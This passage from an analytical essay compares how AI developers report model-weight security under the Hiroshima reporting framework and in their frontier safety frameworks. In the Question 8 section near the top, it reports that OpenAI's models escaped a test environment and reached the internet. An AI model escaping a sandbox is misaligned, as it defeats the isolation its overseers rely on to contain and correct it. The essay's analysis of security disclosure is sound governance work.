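The new form also no longer requires companies to state how often they review their security measures, a useful detail that version 1.0 collected. The box in 11.A has only the word "regularly". A separate question asks how often companies review their risk management in general, so some may give an interval there.

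Each part has a box for responsibilities that the company has delegated by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. Choosing it is sensible for a company that builds an application on someone else's model, but would be wrong for a developer that keeps its own weights in a public cloud, because the developer still controls who may read the files.

Question 8, on testing, is more specific. Its checkboxes include isolating the network from outside access and restricting outbound internet connections to a list of permitted destinations. In its first-round report, OpenAI wrote that its secure test environments had restricted access, audit logs and monitoring, but did not mention limits on outbound connections. Fifteen months later, its models got out of a test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI may have had such limits in 2025 without reporting them, but a direct question would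 have made it harder to leave them out of the report.

### Eight answers from the first round

The table compares answers on the same five points from ABEJA, Preferred Networks, NTT, NEC, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and from Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* report. ABEJA filed in November 2025 and the others in April 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, NEC and NTT published second-round reports in October 2026, so some of their practices may have changed.

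| Company | Ranking | Access | Storage | Review | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | By importance of the asset | Follows importance | "Highly secure" cloud servers | At least yearly | Internal rules prohibit insider threats |
| Preferred Networks | Not stated | Decided for each product after security testing | Decided for each product after security testing | Policy yearly, implementation in stages | Monitors logs, permissions and changes to permissions |
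| NTT | Not stated | Restricted | Version control for models and datasets | At least yearly | Has a detection programme |
| NEC | Business owners define important information | Owners manage it strictly | Measures depend on how critical the system is | Twice a year | Alerts for leaks and unusual behaviour |
| OpenAI | Unreleased weights are core intellectual property | Only people whose roles require it | Secured infrastructure with physical and cryptographic protection | Continuous, with an outside audit at least yearly | Dedicated team |
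| Microsoft | Stricter controls for higher risks, such as highly capable models | Least privilege, granted when needed | Weights encrypted in storage and transit | Standards at least yearly | Dedicated team |
| Google | Not stated | Zero-trust architecture | Google's own infrastructure | Routine, with no interval | Dedicated team |
| Anthropic | Refers to its website | Refers to its website | Refers to its website | Refers to its website | Refers to its website |

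ABEJA states most directly that access should depend on an asset's importance, but it doesn't describe its importance ranks or who may access assets at each rank. Its short answer may still be reasonable, because the company publishes its language model and says it uses essentially only public information as training data. Its most sensitive assets are therefore probably unreleased model versions, keys and customers' information, which the question about weights barely covers.

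ABEJA's answer on insider threats is weaker. Asked whether it had a programme to detect them, the company replied that it had internal regulations prohibiting them. These would let it discipline a thief but wouldn't help it notice the theft. In another answer, ABEJA mentions real-time monitoring of its systems, which might detect some insiders.

Preferred Networks chooses security measures separately for each product because its products work differently. This makes sense if one model runs on a customer's machines and another on the company's own. But two products may use the same weights, which are only as secure as their least protected copy. A company that works this way needs a minimum level of protection for every copy of the weights, and Preferred Networks doesn't mention one.

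NTT's answer describes systems that combine existing models with a search through a customer's documents, and says NTT does no additional training or fine-tuning on these models. Elsewhere in the report, though, NTT describes filtering data for language models it provides, and research on small models for Japanese. Its restrictions on "trained models and datasets" may cover the weights of those models too, but the answer is unclear on this and reads as if weight security were mainly a question for the future.

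NEC comes closest to describing the whole process from ownership to protection. Each business owner identifies important information, and the level of protection depends on how critical the system is. According to its website, NEC also classifies corporate secrets by security level. It scans its internet-facing servers for vulnerabilities four times a year and reviews its security measures at a named meeting twice a year. An auditor could check these frequencies by asking for eight sets of scan results and four sets of minutes from the past two years, whereas a claim of continuous review would be harder to check.

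Microsoft's answer is the most detailed of the eight. The company says it separates development from production, gives staff access only for as long as they need it, and has its red teams assume the attacker already has inside access. This last practice is valuable because it tests the controls that remain once an attacker is past the login. Microsoft also says it encrypts weights in storage, which is much less informative because cloud services now do this by default.

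OpenAI refers to six measures it has published for securing AI infrastructure, including trusted computing for AI chips and the isolation of networks and customers from one another. Its answer doesn't make clear how far it has implemented each one. OpenAI does say that a board committee oversees its security programme and that an independent auditor reviews the programme at least once a year.

Google says it develops, trains and stores its frontier models within its own infrastructure. This avoids dependence on another cloud provider, but it is unclear how many Google staff can access the weights. Google also says it was the first to introduce "zero trust", in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everyone inside the company's network. Google doesn't explain how it applies this to weight files.

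In its Hiroshima report, Anthropic answered almost every question with a link to its Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Anyone who compared only the Hiroshima reports would conclude that Anthropic had disclosed the least, although it has published unusually detailed accounts of its egress limits and two-party controls elsewhere. Linking lets a company keep its answers current, but readers lose a fixed record of what it claimed on a particular date.

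### Larger companies and better practices

OECD (2025) analysed the first-round reports and found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. Larger firms can afford a separate insider threat team, but also staff to write longer reports. The OECD had only the companies' own accounts, so the finding may partly reflect more detailed reporting.

Four of the eight companies report paying outsiders who find flaws in their systems. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google describe bug bounty programmes, and Anthropic runs private ones. The other four, ABEJA, Preferred Networks, NTT and NEC, answered that they had no incentive programme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since NTT and NEC are very large. The four American companies may receive more attacks on widely used public services, or bug bounties may be less common among Japanese companies. Bounties provide some evidence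 about security that doesn't depend on a company's own staff, though few programmes would allow an outsider to try to steal the model weights.

The OECD does not review or verify the reports before it publishes them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code of conduct or count as an endorsement. According to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, one benefit of the reports is that companies can learn from how others manage risks. Unverified answers can serve that purpose well, though they are not enough for a customer deciding whether to trust Microsoft with a valuable model. For example, a security manager at a small developer can copy Microsoft's practice of assuming inside access without proof that Microsoft always follows it.

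OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* reports that several participants thought publishing even a modest report should be celebrated, not penalised. Such leniency is a fair way to persuade companies to start reporting, especially when Meta and xAI can avoid criticism of their answers by giving none. The argument for it weakens with each reporting round, because a company that gets the same credit for one sentence as for ten pages has little reason to write more.

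### Promises about more dangerous models

The Hiroshima answers mostly describe existing measures. Companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when their models become more dangerous. Microsoft traces its framework to voluntary commitments that it and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. It requires further review and security measures before deploying a model it rates as high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy, and it promises to pause if it can't reduce the risk enough.

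The next table shows the attackers and triggers in five companies' frameworks, using versions from 2025.

| Company and version | Attackers it aims to stop | Trigger for stronger security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders, but not states that specifically target the company | For example, a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons |
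| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed class of attacker | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level recommended for each capability | SL2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 or SL4 for accelerating or automating AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | No fixed class of attacker | A model that could help cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks or through chemical or biological weapons |
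| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | None; the standard applies to all critical model information |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's scale. Its levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company argues that strict security at one developer achieves little if others with similar models don't match it. This holds for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one poorly protected model, but it also gives each company a reason to delay stricter security until the others adopt it.

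xAI's "motivated non-state attacker" could be a lone hacker or a well-funded crime syndicate, which RAND places at different levels. In a draft from February 2025, xAI only intended to reach this standard, while in August it stated that it had done so. The claim became stronger, but xAI did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check it.

Under its framework, Meta limits access to a model in the most dangerous category to a small number of experts and stops developing it. Meta promises to protect such a model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use the commercial condition to reject almost any expensive measure, including some needed to stop a capable thief.

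OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability and before it further develops one with Critical capability. The timing matters because a thief can steal a checkpoint months before the model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

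In 2026 OpenAI also described its protections in a governance framework written for California's AI law, according to CIO Dive. This may matter more than any change of wording, because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework.

Anthropic introduced its stronger security standard in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it. A few days earlier, it had narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request more access. At the example developer, this would exclude at least 82 of the 200 staff: 50 researchers, 10 evaluators, 12 training engineers and 10 serving engineers. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic still had controls that would hinder sophisticated insiders, such as two-party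 approval, but it no longer promised that those controls would be enough to stop them.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped its promise to hold back a model unilaterally if the required safeguards were not ready. The company had concluded that the world would not be safer if it paused while less careful developers continued. Instead, it began to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of security goals. Outsiders now have more information about Anthropic's security, but they can no longer hold the company to its earlier promise. They would be able to see if it missed one of the roadmap's public goals, but Anthropic does not treat those goals as binding.

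### Independent gradings

Several organisations grade AI companies' safety practices, mostly using public documents. The non-profit SaferAI rates how well companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has a panel of experts grade companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower.

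The two gradings have the same leaders but rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI put Meta two percentage points ahead, a gap small enough to come from the choice of criteria, while the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Weight security is only one part of what these organisations assess, so a company with excellent data centres and a poor plan for testing its models could receive a low grade overall.

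Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores individual disclosures, which makes its judgements easier to check. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquires training data, even though OpenAI had stated that the data for two of its models included public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. If security disclosures were scored as strictly, a description such as "highly secure cloud servers" would probably also score 0.

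Grades that depend on disclosure can be inaccurate. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores badly, and one that publishes an impressive policy but ignores it may score well until an insider reveals that. To grade weight security itself, an organisation would need confidential evidence, such as the results of penetration tests on the research cluster.

### How much a company can safely disclose

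Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. A thief who knew the egress limit could stay below it, and a criminal who knew the names of the 13 people who can take part in copying the example developer's weights would know whom to bribe or threaten. An attacker could use a list of unpatched software until the flaws were fixed. The OECD tells companies not to include confidential or sensitive information in their reports.

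Much of what customers and the public need to know is less sensitive. An attacker gains little from learning that at least two people must approve each copy, and might even be deterred. An attacker also gains little from learning how often the company reviews access, what the latest outside test covered or which class of attacker the company aims to stop. A leading intelligence service is likely to find out for itself that a company can't stop it, even if the company keeps quiet for fear of inviting an attack. Customers and governments, however, may then wrongly assume that the model is safe.

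The example developer could write the following in 11.E without giving a thief much help:

> No employee can copy our unreleased weights alone. Fewer than 20 people can take part in authorising a copy, and we review their access every three months. We aim to stop organised criminals and insiders, but do not expect to stop a leading state. An outside team tested our research cluster this year and did not obtain the weights.

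This is about as long as ABEJA's answers on security, but it makes several claims that an auditor could check by counting the people, looking at the dates of the reviews and reading the testers' report. The developer would have to do more work before making these claims and might face legal trouble if they were wrong, which helps explain why companies prefer general wording.

When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a company can show it to an auditor or regulator and publish only the conclusion. The EU's code already works partly this way, because its signatories justify their security measures in a report to the AI Office. An Illinois bill that would introduce third-party audits of model safety had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature when CIO Dive reported on it. Confidential review protects the details, but the public then has to trust the auditor's competence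 and independence. The auditor's published conclusion should therefore identify the systems examined, the attacker assumed and any evidence the company withheld.
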